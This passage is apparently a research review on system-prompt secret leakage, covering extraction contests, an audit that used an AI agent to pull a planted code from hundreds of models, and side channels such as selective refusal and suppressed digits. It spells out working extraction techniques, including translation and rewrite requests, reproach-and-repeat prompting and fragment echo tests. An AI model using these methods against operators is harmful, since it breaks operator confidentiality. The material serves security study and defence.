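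Their proof assumes that each reply depends only on the public conversation. They point out that standard chat software discards a model's private reasoning after each turn. Suppose the conversation shows the pattern "_ A T", so that both CAT and HAT are possible, and the player guesses C. The answer must be yes if the word is CAT and no if it is HAT. But the model receives the same conversation in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each and cannot always answer correctly in both.

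In a test of Gemini 3, the model's reasoning summary showed that it had chosen GALAXY on the first turn. When the player asked about the letter A, the model reasoned from the word JUNGLE instead and answered that the word had no A.

The proof has a gap because it requires that the model could have chosen either word given the same conversation. A model that always picks PLANET can answer consistently without memory, while the conversation still leaves other words possible. But the word is hidden only from players who don't know the model's habit, and anyone can discover it by playing a few games. Shannon and Reyzin both assume that the enemy knows how the system works, and such an enemy would already know that the word is PLANET.

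Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games with each of four open models. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. They asked for the word in one branch and asked about a different candidate word in each of the others. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Without private memory, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games. The researchers then gave the models private notes, which the software put back into the prompt each turn. With the best method, the models passed in 76% to 100% of games.

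Those private notes work much like a system prompt, which is why the impossibility result does not apply to Larkfield. The bot reads 18 before every reply, in text that the customer cannot see, so it can stay consistent. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish secrets that a model chooses from those it receives as input. The difference affects what an extraction can find, because the model may have invented a Hangman word at the moment a player extracts it, whereas the discount limit was there from the start and can influence every reply.

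### What only measurement can settle

The theory does not give the number of bits a real model leaks per reply. A questioner needs at least seven replies to find a two-digit value if each reply leaks one bit, and at least 665 if each leaks 0.01 bits. The secrecy condition also does not determine whether a value that the bot never needs, such as an access code, leaks at all.

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated leak rates for seven models under three kinds of attack, including system-prompt extraction. Attacks that adapted to earlier replies needed proportionally fewer queries as the estimated leak rose. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the text, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. Attacks that only reworded a fixed set of requests did not follow the pattern. The estimates measure how much a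 reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not how many bits it revealed about the hidden text.

If a decoder recovers hidden values more often than chance, the replies must carry information about them. A decoder's failure is much weaker evidence that they don't, because another decoder or a better choice of questions might succeed.

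## Contests and audits: getting the model to state the value

The most direct way to test whether a model discloses a hidden value is to plant one and have someone try to extract it. The tester puts a random string in the system prompt, tells the model to protect it, and gives a questioner black-box access. The questioner captures the string if a reply contains it exactly. Researchers call this capture-the-flag, after contests in which security specialists hunt for strings hidden in computer systems.

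Confabulation makes leaks from live products hard to judge. Using a random string as the hidden value solves this problem, because a model that invents an answer will practically never hit the right one, and a program can score the test by searching the replies for the string. The test would suit Larkfield's discount limit much less well, because the bot might write "18" in a delivery date or a shoe size.

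The test also misses the string if the model encodes it or spells it backwards. The model doesn't need the string for any task, and the prompt doesn't include what it opens. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might be less likely to reveal something meaningful, such as a credit-card number.

### The earlier contests

In Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, a model guards a password that the player needs to reach the next level. The game has been online since May 2023, and *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports more than a million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses. According to *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), each exchange consists of one message and one reply, with filters that inspect both. The model doesn't see earlier messages, but players can still adapt by changing their next one. A model can also be the player. GPT-4o extracted the passwords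 for the first four levels using the testing tool described in *PyRIT* (2024).

In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) let players write the defences as well as the attacks. Each player protected an account with an access code and some instructions, and other players tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo print "access granted". Many players wrote the code into their instructions, so attackers learned to extract it first and then enter it. The researchers could use this to detect leaks that a search for the exact code would miss, because an attacker who entered the right code straight after a reply had probably learned it from that reply, even if the reply only hinted at it.

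The game collected more than 126,000 attacks. Players looked at the attacks that had beaten their own accounts and combined the useful parts. Direct requests were the most common attack at first, followed by a role-play trick and later by a rare token that confused the model. A defence that worked in the first week therefore faced much stronger attacks by the ninth, even if no single player had become more skilful.

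The largest contest with full conversations took place in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 defences, which could combine a system prompt with filters that changed the model's output. The secret was a six-character string. Attackers first practised without limit on copies of each defence with random secrets. They then attacked a version with a fixed secret, and their score fell with every new chat they opened.

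Only 4% of the chats (5,461 of 137,063) led to a correct guess, but every defence was broken by at least one team. The 4% rate understates what a determined attacker could do, because the best teams used the practice phase to work out how a particular defence operated. For instance, several defences contained fake secrets, which attackers extracted first and then told the model to ignore.

### The NEVAN audit

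Each of these contests targeted at most a few models, all of them now old. In autumn 2026 Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran the same kind of game on the entire catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models through one interface. They call the audit NEVAN. After removing duplicates they had 363 entries, and they froze the list on 6 October.

A researcher steered the questioner, an AI agent made up of the program OpenCode running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent sent its messages through a server that reported whether an attempt had succeeded but blanked out the string. Otherwise, the agent could have pasted the string into a later message, asked another model to repeat it and scored a false capture. The agent could also have opened a folder containing the string, which only a written rule forbade. The researcher later read the transcripts and found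 that the agent had not used forbidden files for any capture.

The audit dropped each model from the queue as soon as it produced the string, so each new kind of request went only to the models that had not yet produced it. A first round of prepared requests got the string from 234 models. The agent then tried techniques it found in the research literature, which worked on two more. Over about five and a half hours of working alone, it got the string from another 59. Finally, the researcher directed it at the remaining models one at a time, and one more produced the string.

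That makes 296 captures from 363 entries, or 82%. In another 50 entries, the model answered but never produced the string. The other 17 were unusable, for example because the model had gone offline or produced only audio. Without the unusable entries, the figure is 86%. Both percentages are shares of catalogue entries, and some models have several entries. For example, six entries are versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and the agent captured all six.

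When the agent struggled with the last models, it looked for easier ones and captured four released after the freeze. The researchers exclude these four from the 363 but include them when sorting the successful requests by type, for a total of 300.

| Kind of request | First captures | User messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Translate, paraphrase or adapt the instructions in another language | 170 | 1 |
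| Rewrite the instructions in English | 67 | 1 |
| Change the layout of the instructions | 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Label the parts of a text | 21 | 2 |
| Others, including role-play and claims of authority | 36 | 1, except for one conversation of 5 |

### Why a model copies a value it refuses to reveal

In 243 of the 300 captures, the questioner asked the model to translate, rewrite or rearrange its instructions, which contained the secret, rather than asking for the secret itself.

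In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a different automated questioner and adopted two explanations from earlier research for why refusals fail. A model trained to refuse certain kinds of request may not recognise one in an unusual format. Or the model may recognise the request, but its training to be helpful may outweigh its training to keep quiet.

Models generate text one token at a time, which probably contributes too. A good translation leaves serial numbers and codes unchanged, so once a model has translated the sentence that introduces the code, the code is a very probable continuation. The instruction to protect it has to outweigh that probability at each token. This is conjecture, since Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not study why models leak.

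Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the audit's system prompt specifically forbade translation and a simple translation request still captured 116 models. The researchers conclude that each captured model ranked a user's request above the operator's at least once. But an exact match in the final reply could also result from other failures found in studies of written reasoning, such as a model deciding to leave the code out and then copying it anyway.

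### Which models held out

The 50 models that never produced the string include Gemini 3.8 Flash and most of the newest flagships: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7. Half of the 50 are OpenAI models, many of them variants of one another.

The recent models that did produce it include Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also powered the questioner. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced it only in the final phase, when no other model did.

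In several series, the agent captured an earlier version but not a later one: Claude Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5, GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 but not Grok 4.6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash but not 3.6. It seems likely that companies have recently trained their models better against this kind of request, though the audit offers no evidence about how the models were trained.

Some results don't fit a steady improvement. GPT-5 held out, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro also held out, but the agent captured a variant with "ultraspeed" in its name. Differences in training, set-up or luck could explain these cases.

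### What the audit's counts can support

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues acknowledge that the funnel does not separate how well a request works from when they tried it. French accounts for 119 of the 170 captures in languages other than English mainly because they tried it first. The same problem affects the comparison between kinds of request. They planned to try translation first, then the labelling task, then rewriting in English. Translation captured 116 of 346 usable models, or 34%. If no other request came in between, rewriting in English was tried on 209 models and captured 67 of them, or 32%. The other two requests had already failed on those models, so rewriting in English may well be the most effective of the three.

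The researchers also did not repeat each request on each model. Nine models resisted the first translation request and then leaked when the agent asked for other languages, including Irish, Basque and Mongolian. The change of language may have caused the leaks, but a second attempt in French might have worked too.

A failure to capture is weaker evidence than a capture. In the final phase, the agent held 2,723 conversations with 68 models, an average of 40 per model. A model that leaks the string in 5% of conversations has a 13% chance of getting through 40 without a leak, and at a rate of 1% the chance is 67%. These figures assume that the conversations are independent and equally likely to produce a leak, but the real ones covered a dozen kinds of request, and 342 were experiments with echoes and indirect signs.

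A more skilled questioner might also have captured more values. According to the researchers, the agent did not change strategy on its own, and a person had to redirect it when it got stuck. Even if a model never states the exact value, a questioner may still be able to infer it from the model's behavior. MiMo-V2.6-Pro never stated the string, but it refused more often to repeat a list that contained a piece of it.

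### One message or many

At least 272 of NEVAN's 300 captures took a single message. This shows that one message is often enough, but not that longer conversations add nothing, because most of the agent's attempts were single messages. Zheng and colleagues likewise report that one request was enough for 33 of 41 commercial models and that the other eight needed a longer conversation. They used a much looser criterion, however, counting an extraction as successful if different requests produced similar descriptions. In 68% of cases the result contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model could write without any hidden prompt.

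In the SaTML data, attacks seem to have succeeded more often in longer chats, though not in the longest ones. Debenedetti and colleagues' percentages imply that about 3% of chats with one attacker message succeeded, compared with about 11% of chats with four to seven. The rate was only about 6% for chats with more than seven. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that single-message tests are inadequate. But chat length may not fully explain the differences, because attackers chose when to stop. They had reason to continue when the model seemed cooperative, and the scoring rewarded them for staying in the same chat.

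A longer conversation also gives the questioner more attempts. Much of the research on this concerns requests for harmful content, not hidden values. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% with one message and 86% over five, and attributes the gain to gradual steering. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some requests are harder than others, so steering may account for part of the gain.

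According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a higher success rate may reflect better messages, better decisions about what to try next, or simply a larger search budget. For a fair comparison, *SEMA-Auto* (2026) normally judges only the last reply of a conversation and treats success at any turn as a separate measure.

Comparisons that try to control for this have had mixed results. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave each conversation one attempt and still found that success rose with the number of turns. But its single messages came from a different attack generator, so the conversations may have used better prompts. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a questioner trained against AI agents reached a peak success rate of 73.1% with single messages and 77.4% with up to three turns.

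An average gain can also come mostly from one type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on AI agents that make payments. In one family of attacks, which used forged data, conversations raised the number of forbidden transfers from 1 to 112 in about 2,180 attempts, while the results for the other families hardly changed.

### How much repetition adds

The most informative older experiment on hidden text is in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave ten models a system prompt with task instructions and reference documents, and counted a reply as a leak if it reproduced most of either. Each conversation had two user messages. They varied whether the first message asked for the hidden text, and whether the second repeated the request, reproached the model for forgetting to comply, or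 did both.

| First message | Second message | Average leak rate on the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Reproach | 21.0% |
| Ordinary question | Reproach and request | 57.5% |
| Ordinary question with request | Request again, usually reworded | 47.2% |
| Ordinary question with request | Reproach and request | 86.5% |

Models leaked about 17% of the time after a first request and 47% of the time after a second. Repetition may not explain the whole increase, because the first request came at the end of an ordinary question, while the second stood alone and may have been easier to follow. When models received their first request in the second message, together with a reproach, they leaked in 57.5% of cases.

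The last row of the table allows cleaner comparisons. An earlier request raised the leak rate by 29 points, from 57.5% to 86.5%, when the second message was of the same kind. The reproach raised it by 39 points, from 47.2% to 86.5%, when there was an earlier request in both cases. The effect of the reproach varied by model. GPT-4's leak rate rose from 22.5% to 100%, but Claude 2.1 and Gemini leaked somewhat less often with the reproach than without it.

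These numbers are a poor guide to how a current model with a confidentiality instruction would behave. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the basic prompts in this experiment contained no instruction to keep anything secret. The second request was also usually worded differently from the first, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of exact repetition.

Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt whose text they knew and scored the best extraction by how similar its meaning was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. One version of their questioner sent only plain requests, and another picked at random from a list of request types. The full version tracked which types had worked and used those more often, while still trying less tested ones.

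| Questioner | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Random choice of type | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Choice guided by earlier replies | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

Making more plain requests brought no improvement. Varying the requests helped, and guided choice reached 0.867 with half as many attempts as random choice. For someone with only three attempts, the plain request was the best of the three methods. The result comes from one model, but in a similar test on six others, the guided questioner beat an unguided one on five.

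Similarity is a crude measure of whether a model has revealed a single hidden value. A summary of the Larkfield prompt could score very well without including the 18, and a tenth request that produced the number might barely change the score. The plateau therefore doesn't rule out that repeating a request could, in rare cases, reveal the value. But it suggests that a model that gives the same summary each time it gets a plain request is unlikely to say much more when asked again in the same way.

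A test of exact repetition would send the same request to a model with a planted string, many times in fresh sessions and equally often within a single conversation. The fresh sessions would show how often the model reveals the string by chance, and any difference between the two rates would show the effect of the conversation. None of the experiments above makes that comparison. They provide considerably stronger evidence that changing the request helps extract the string than that repeating it does.

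## Confirming a guess: replies that change when the guess is right

Suppose Larkfield also gives its bot a staff access code, K7QX, with an order never to reveal any part of it. A customer asks the bot to copy out four strings: B4T, M2W, K7Q and R9D. The bot copies three of them and declines to write K7Q. The customer typed K7Q themselves, so they would have learned nothing from seeing it copied, but they can infer from the refusal that it is probably part of the code.

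Selective refusal means refusing only, or differently, when the user's guess is right. How much the questioner learns from a refusal depends on how often the bot also refuses wrong guesses. If the hidden value is K7Q, and the bot refuses that guess in 40% of attempts and other strings in 1%, a single refusal multiplies the odds on K7Q by 40. If the bot refused both equally often, a refusal would not change the odds.

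### Why fragments matter

Each character of the 16-character code in the NEVAN audit could be any of 62 letters and digits, so the code had 62¹⁶ possible values, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸. Someone trying a billion whole codes a second would need about 1.5 trillion years to try them all.

If the questioner can confirm one position at a time, the numbers of candidates for each position add up instead of multiplying. With 62 candidates for each of 16 positions, finding the whole value takes at most 992 checks, and about 500 on average.

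Programmers have long known about this problem in ordinary software. *NIFuzz* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring how much information programs leak, describes a password checker that compares a guess with the password character by character and stops at the first mismatch. The checker takes slightly longer with each correct character, so an attacker who times it precisely can find the characters in order. Its yes or no answer also unavoidably leaks a little, because the checker must accept the right password.

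The figure of 992 assumes that the questioner knows the code's length and alphabet and can ask about a single position. It also assumes that the model reacts to every correct character and never to a wrong one. The questioner can fairly easily make up for missed reactions by repeating each check. If the model reacts to a correct character only 40% of the time, asking six times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction, and raises the maximum for one pass to about 6,000 checks. If none of the 62 candidates for a position produced a reaction, the questioner would know they had missed the correct one.

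Single characters are harder to confirm. A model cannot balk at every K, because it needs the letter to write English, so in practice the questioner has to guess fragments long enough for the model to connect them with the secret.

### The echo test in the NEVAN audit

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tried this on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had never stated the code. They asked it to repeat lists of random three-character strings. They added "Hpw", the first three characters of the code, to some lists and the same letters in lower case to others. They then ran the test on two more models, with 20 attempts per model for each kind of list.

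| Model | Refusals, no fragment | Refusals, "Hpw" added | Refusals, "hpw" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In one reply, MiMo repeated the full list and added that it could not comment on whether any entry matched the protected code. In two others, it left out the last item and explained that the item overlapped with confidential information. In a fourth, it refused to repeat any of the list because a fragment in it seemed related to the code. The researchers don't state whether they counted leaving out an item as a refusal.

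An omission with that explanation confirms the fragment in one reply, without statistics. The system prompt had told the model not to reveal the code and not to confirm or deny guesses, and MiMo's attempt to follow the first instruction broke the second. DeepSeek never mentioned the secret or gave a reason for refusing, so a questioner could expose it only by comparing many replies.

The difference was far from consistent, since both models still repeated "Hpw" in at least half of the attempts, but it was probably not due to chance. If the fragment had made no difference, all eight of MiMo's refusals would have fallen on the "Hpw" lists, rather than the lists without a fragment, in only about one in 600 experiments. All ten of DeepSeek's refusals would have done so in about one in 4,600.

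Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe MiMo's behaviour as case-sensitive, but the evidence for that is weaker. Chance would produce a gap of eight refusals to three about 8% of the time. DeepSeek's gap of ten to none is much more convincing, and it also rules out that the model was reacting to the presence of the extra item rather than its content. Gemini's lack of refusals in 20 attempts is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%.

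The researchers made 342 attempts of this kind on 12 models, without a capture. A code pieced together from refusals would not have counted as a capture, but they don't report recovering a full code that way either. They leave a thorough study of the effect to later work.

They also had an advantage over a stranger, because whoever chose "Hpw" already knew the code. There are 238,328 possible three-character strings, and at most 14 occur in a 16-character code. With 25 new strings per list and a model that reacts to a match 40% of the time, a stranger would need about 1,600 lists on average to get the first reaction. Neighbouring fragments share two characters, so the questioner would then have only 62 candidates for each further character. The whole code might take fewer than 2,000 lists, which a script could send in a day.

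This estimate assumes that every fragment works as well as "Hpw", the only one the audit tested. A model may recognise the start of a code more easily than three characters from the middle, particularly if those characters are split across two tokens. Harmless lists would also have to cause few refusals, since each false alarm requires further checks.

### Testing a guess about a whole prompt

A questioner can also test a guess without stating it, by comparing the bot's ordinary replies with those of a copy given the guessed prompt. In 2025, Levin and colleagues published Prompt Detective, a test of this kind for owners of a system prompt who suspect that another service is using it. Researchers call this problem prompt membership inference. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the method and adapt it to detect political or religious steering.

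The owner sends the same set of questions, several times each, to the suspect service and to a model running the known prompt. A program converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the vectors from each side and measures how similar the two averages are. Then it randomly shuffles the replies to each question between the two sides and measures again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the owner concludes that the prompts differ.

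Otherwise, the test reports insufficient evidence. It can therefore rule out a wrong guess but cannot fully prove a right one, because a wrong guess that barely affects the replies is not ruled out either.

Kröger and Barkett compared replies from four models before and after a supposed change to the system prompt. For each topic, they asked five general questions that GPT-4o had written. Their results add up to 650 comparisons. The test detected 444 of 454 real changes (98%) and raised a false alarm in 5 of the 196 cases where the prompt had stayed the same (2.6%). Most of the changes were large, such as an added line that made the model a devout Christian or a believer in a conspiracy theory. The 50 comparisons on Grok 4 all used the same pair of prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 50 comparisons across different prompts would be.

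To use such a test on the Larkfield bot, a customer would build one copy with a limit of 18 and another with a limit of 20, then see which copy's replies differed from the real bot's. Changing one number is a much smaller change than a religious conversion, but these tests can detect very small changes. Kröger and Barkett report that Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could shift the replies detectably.

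*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case of this on five small open models, comparing replies without a system message to replies with one that contained a single space. An existing test of reply text detected a difference in three models. The space was probably not the only change, since adding a system message normally adds role markers too. With a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, the same test detected a difference in four models, and another test, which also uses the model's probabilities, detected it in all five.

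This sensitivity makes it harder to confirm a single value. As the name *prompt* membership suggests, the test checks the whole text at once. If the customer's copy has the right limit but a misplaced comma elsewhere, the test may report a difference and lead the customer to reject a correct guess. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) develops a test that tolerates differences as small as those produced by harmless rewordings, but it works only for replies with two possible values, such as yes and no. A haggling customer already gets such replies and can use them to find the limit without building a copy.

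The copy must also run on the same model with the same surrounding text, which outsiders often don't know. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 model services on OpenRouter and found that the token counts of 44% did not match the model's official chat template. Some of these services were adding hidden system prompts, which the researchers found by comparing the input token count each service reported with their own count for the same messages. One service reported 25 tokens too many. The discrepancy shows that hidden text exists and roughly how long it is, and the model cannot prevent this by refusing because it does not write the count.

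Other aspects of behaviour reveal much less about a hidden prompt. Wang and colleagues wanted to check which model a service was running, whatever its prompt, so they recorded which of several equivalent tools the model chose to call. Across three system messages on the five models, their test wrongly reported a changed model in one of 15 comparisons where only the prompt had changed, while the text-based test did so in ten.

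### Refusing right and wrong guesses alike

A bot can avoid selective refusal by refusing every guess in the same way. If it gave one fixed reply to every guess about its access code, it would meet the secrecy condition for guesses, no matter how many the customer made.

Government agencies have a similar practice. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and American lawyers now call this a Glomar response.

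The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide. Suppose a police force answers "no records" about most people and "neither confirm nor deny" about the few it is investigating. Anyone who compares the replies for two names can then tell who is under investigation. MiMo has the same problem, which politer wording would not fix.

An official can avoid the problem by applying the rule before opening the file, but a language model can't, because its context window contains the value every time it replies. It has to answer as if the value were something else. People can also challenge a Glomar response in court, where judges have required agencies to justify it and have sometimes rejected it. Chatbots have no such check on overuse, and a customer whom Larkfield's bot refuses for no good reason will probably go to another shop.

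### What uniform refusal costs

A bot can refuse all direct guesses about an access code in the same way and stay almost as useful, since customers have no reason to ask about the code. Uniform refusal is a bigger problem when the bot has to handle strings for legitimate reasons. If Larkfield's bot refused to repeat any short mixture of letters and digits, it could not read an order number back to a customer.

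In that case, the better policy is to comply every time. The bot can repeat whatever the customer typed, as Gemini did, because the customer already has it. The instruction in the NEVAN system prompt never to reveal the code in any form made this difficult, because a model can easily take it to include fragments that the user supplied. An operator could add an exception for copying the user's own text, but the audit did not test one.

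A model can't give uniform replies in some tasks, such as haggling over discounts or releasing information to anyone with the right password. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to reveal the subject of a research symposium to users who supplied an access phrase, but refused a user who supplied the correct one. A model that always refused would leak nothing about the phrase, but it would be useless to the people entitled to the information.

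Models that refuse reliably may also refuse too often. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models answered questions only when the accompanying documents supported an answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but wrongly refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered. The test involved no secrets, so the figures don't carry over directly to hidden values, but they suggest that a low rate of missed refusals can simply reflect excessive caution.

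### Why it is hard to train

The usual training methods are poorly suited to teaching uniform refusal. A human judge who sees a bot decline to repeat K7Q will probably approve, because the bot seems to have protected its code. The judge can see the fault only by comparing that reply with replies to other strings, or to the same string under a different code. Developers would have to reward a model for giving the same distribution of replies across many versions of the context, which can't be assessed from a single reply.

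To estimate the gap between the refusal rates for right and wrong guesses to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 770 replies of each kind if both rates are near 50%. A patient questioner could still exploit a smaller gap.

Ordinary secrecy training may even make selective refusal worse. A model that learns never to write a protected string has to detect when the string is about to appear, and a refusal that depends on this detection reveals it to the user. This is conjecture, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not study the models' training. Their results do show that explicit written instructions are not enough, since MiMo and DeepSeek were both told not to confirm guesses and their refusals still confirmed one.

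Even a model that treated every guess alike could leak the value in replies to people who were not guessing, for instance through suppression.

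## Experiments on ordinary answers that never state the value

The Larkfield bot has no reason to refuse a customer who asks how to waterproof boots, because the question isn't a guess at its access code. Researchers have tested whether answers to such questions still depend on a hidden value, and whether someone who collects enough answers can work out the value.

### Recovering a prompt from its replies

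In *Language Model Inversion*, an early study, Morris, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover whole prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. They found that replacing one word of a text with a synonym still changed these probabilities slightly many tokens later. They trained a second model to turn the probabilities back into a prompt, and it reconstructed word for word 27% of the prompts given to Llama-2 7B. A version given only the text of replies from the chat form of Llama-2 7B reconstructed no prompts exactly.

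Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, were much more successful using only the text of replies. With 64 replies per prompt, they recovered 21% of prompts exactly from the chat model and 41% from the plain one. To recover system prompts, they asked each bot ordinary questions about itself, such as what a user could do with it. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, returned to using probabilities, tracked them over several steps of a reply, and in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. Most companies don't give users these probabilities.

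These methods work largely because a prompt determines what the replies are about. The replies from Larkfield's bot are about boots and returns, so a reader could guess much of its prompt from a few conversations. The access code doesn't affect the subject of the replies, so a reconstruction could get everything else right and still have the code wrong.

### Digits behind lists of random numbers

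Fairoze and colleagues tested whether a hidden value affects a model's replies even when the replies don't require it. They used eight commercial models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The system prompt contained a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and an instruction to keep it confidential.

The researchers first asked each model for the number directly, using five requests with each of four secrets. The models refused all 160 times. Because each model got only 20 attempts, and the requests were fairly blunt, this doesn't show that the models would never state the number.

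The researchers then gave the models 18 kinds of harmless task. Some asked for many random numbers of the same length as the secret, in a list, grid or table. Others asked for a few random digits, or for ordinary text such as a recipe or a quiz. For each model and length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies per task for each secret. They used most of the replies to train decoders, mainly small language models that predicted the secret one digit at a time, and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing. This setup is the predicate inference game with ten possible answers per digit instead of yes or no.

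| Length of secret | Best results | Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Every secret, on six models | 99% and 37% of secrets |
| 2 digits | Every secret, on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very little leakage |
| 4 digits | 82% of secrets on Opus, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | No better than chance |
| 8 digits | 41% of digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reported as no better than chance |

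Identical decoders trained on the same replies, but with the secrets shuffled, did almost no better than guessing, so the training method was not creating the effect.

The two resistant models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, may not be equally resistant. Fairoze and colleagues state that neither beat chance at four digits or more. But they also report that decoders found the first of eight digits more than 30% of the time on all eight models except GPT-5.4 nano. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so Grok 4.1 Fast must have leaked something about that digit.

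The table shows only the most successful combination of task and decoder for each model and length. The perfect scores at two digits also depended on training the decoders on replies for every tested value, which an attacker could do too because only 100 two-digit values exist. In another test, the researchers left ten values out of the training and put three other two-digit numbers in the context. The decoders then recovered only 38% of the left-out secrets on Opus and 54% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though guessing would recover 1%.

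The 82% at four digits came from an adaptive attack, which used earlier replies to choose the next request. The attacker asked for random numbers, predicted the secret's first digit from them, then asked for random numbers beginning with that digit, and repeated the process for the remaining digits. Fixed requests recovered 44% on Opus. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive attack did worse than fixed requests, recovering 23% compared with 44%.

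Narrowing the range could help the attacker. A list of 100 random four-digit numbers has about a 1% chance of containing any given number, so a number's absence is almost no evidence that it is the secret. Once the attacker knows the first three digits, only ten numbers remain, and a list of 100 drawn from those ten should contain each about ten times. If one never appears, it is probably the secret.

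### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leak comes from suppression. A model told to keep a number private writes it less often than chance, and a decoder can detect the shortage. They measure it as:

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the numbers of the same length that the model writes. P(uniform) is how often it would appear by chance, which is 1 in 100 for two digits. Suppression is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it at the chance rate. Suppose Larkfield's bot, with its limit of 18, wrote 10,000 two-digit numbers. About 100 of them would be 18 by chance. If only 37 were, suppression would be 0.63, the value the researchers measured for Opus.

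Complete suppression would be easy to spot in a long list of evenly drawn numbers, like the missing 18 in the earlier example.

Real models, however, don't draw numbers evenly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that lists of numbers are more even than single picks, though chat-trained models repeat themselves less than a random process would. Such training also makes models avoid round numbers, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). If a list from the Larkfield bot has no 20, that is therefore weak evidence that the limit is 20. The attacker has to know how often the model writes 20 when it is protecting some other number, which a decoder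 learns in training.

The suppression score allows for these habits because the researchers average it over many randomly chosen secrets. For example, a model that always writes 42 would write its secret only in the one case out of 100 where the secret is 42, so its average rate would still be 1 in 100 and its suppression 0. A score well above 0 therefore means that the numbers the model writes depend on its secret.

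The numbers a model picks most often might even help the decoder. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. If a secrecy instruction has a similar effect, unusually many 37s could be a sign that the model is avoiding 42.

Decoders identified the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets every time. Avoiding the exact secret cannot explain this, because a list of random eight-digit numbers would almost never contain it anyway. The model must also have changed how often it wrote other numbers that resembled the secret, perhaps by avoiding those with the same first digit.

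### How well suppression explains the leak

Models that suppressed their secret more also leaked it more. The rank correlation across the eight models was 0.95, where 1 means both measures rank the models identically. Most of this comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Within the leaky group, the correlation was 0.50, but with only three models in this analysis it can take just four values, so it provides almost no evidence about whether suppression explains their differences. Opus suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) and leaked more.

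The test with other numbers in the context is better evidence. Decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance on four of six models, but never did better than chance on the unprotected numbers. Opus wrote the protected number about 2 to 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. Decoders could therefore recover a number in the context only when the model was protecting it.

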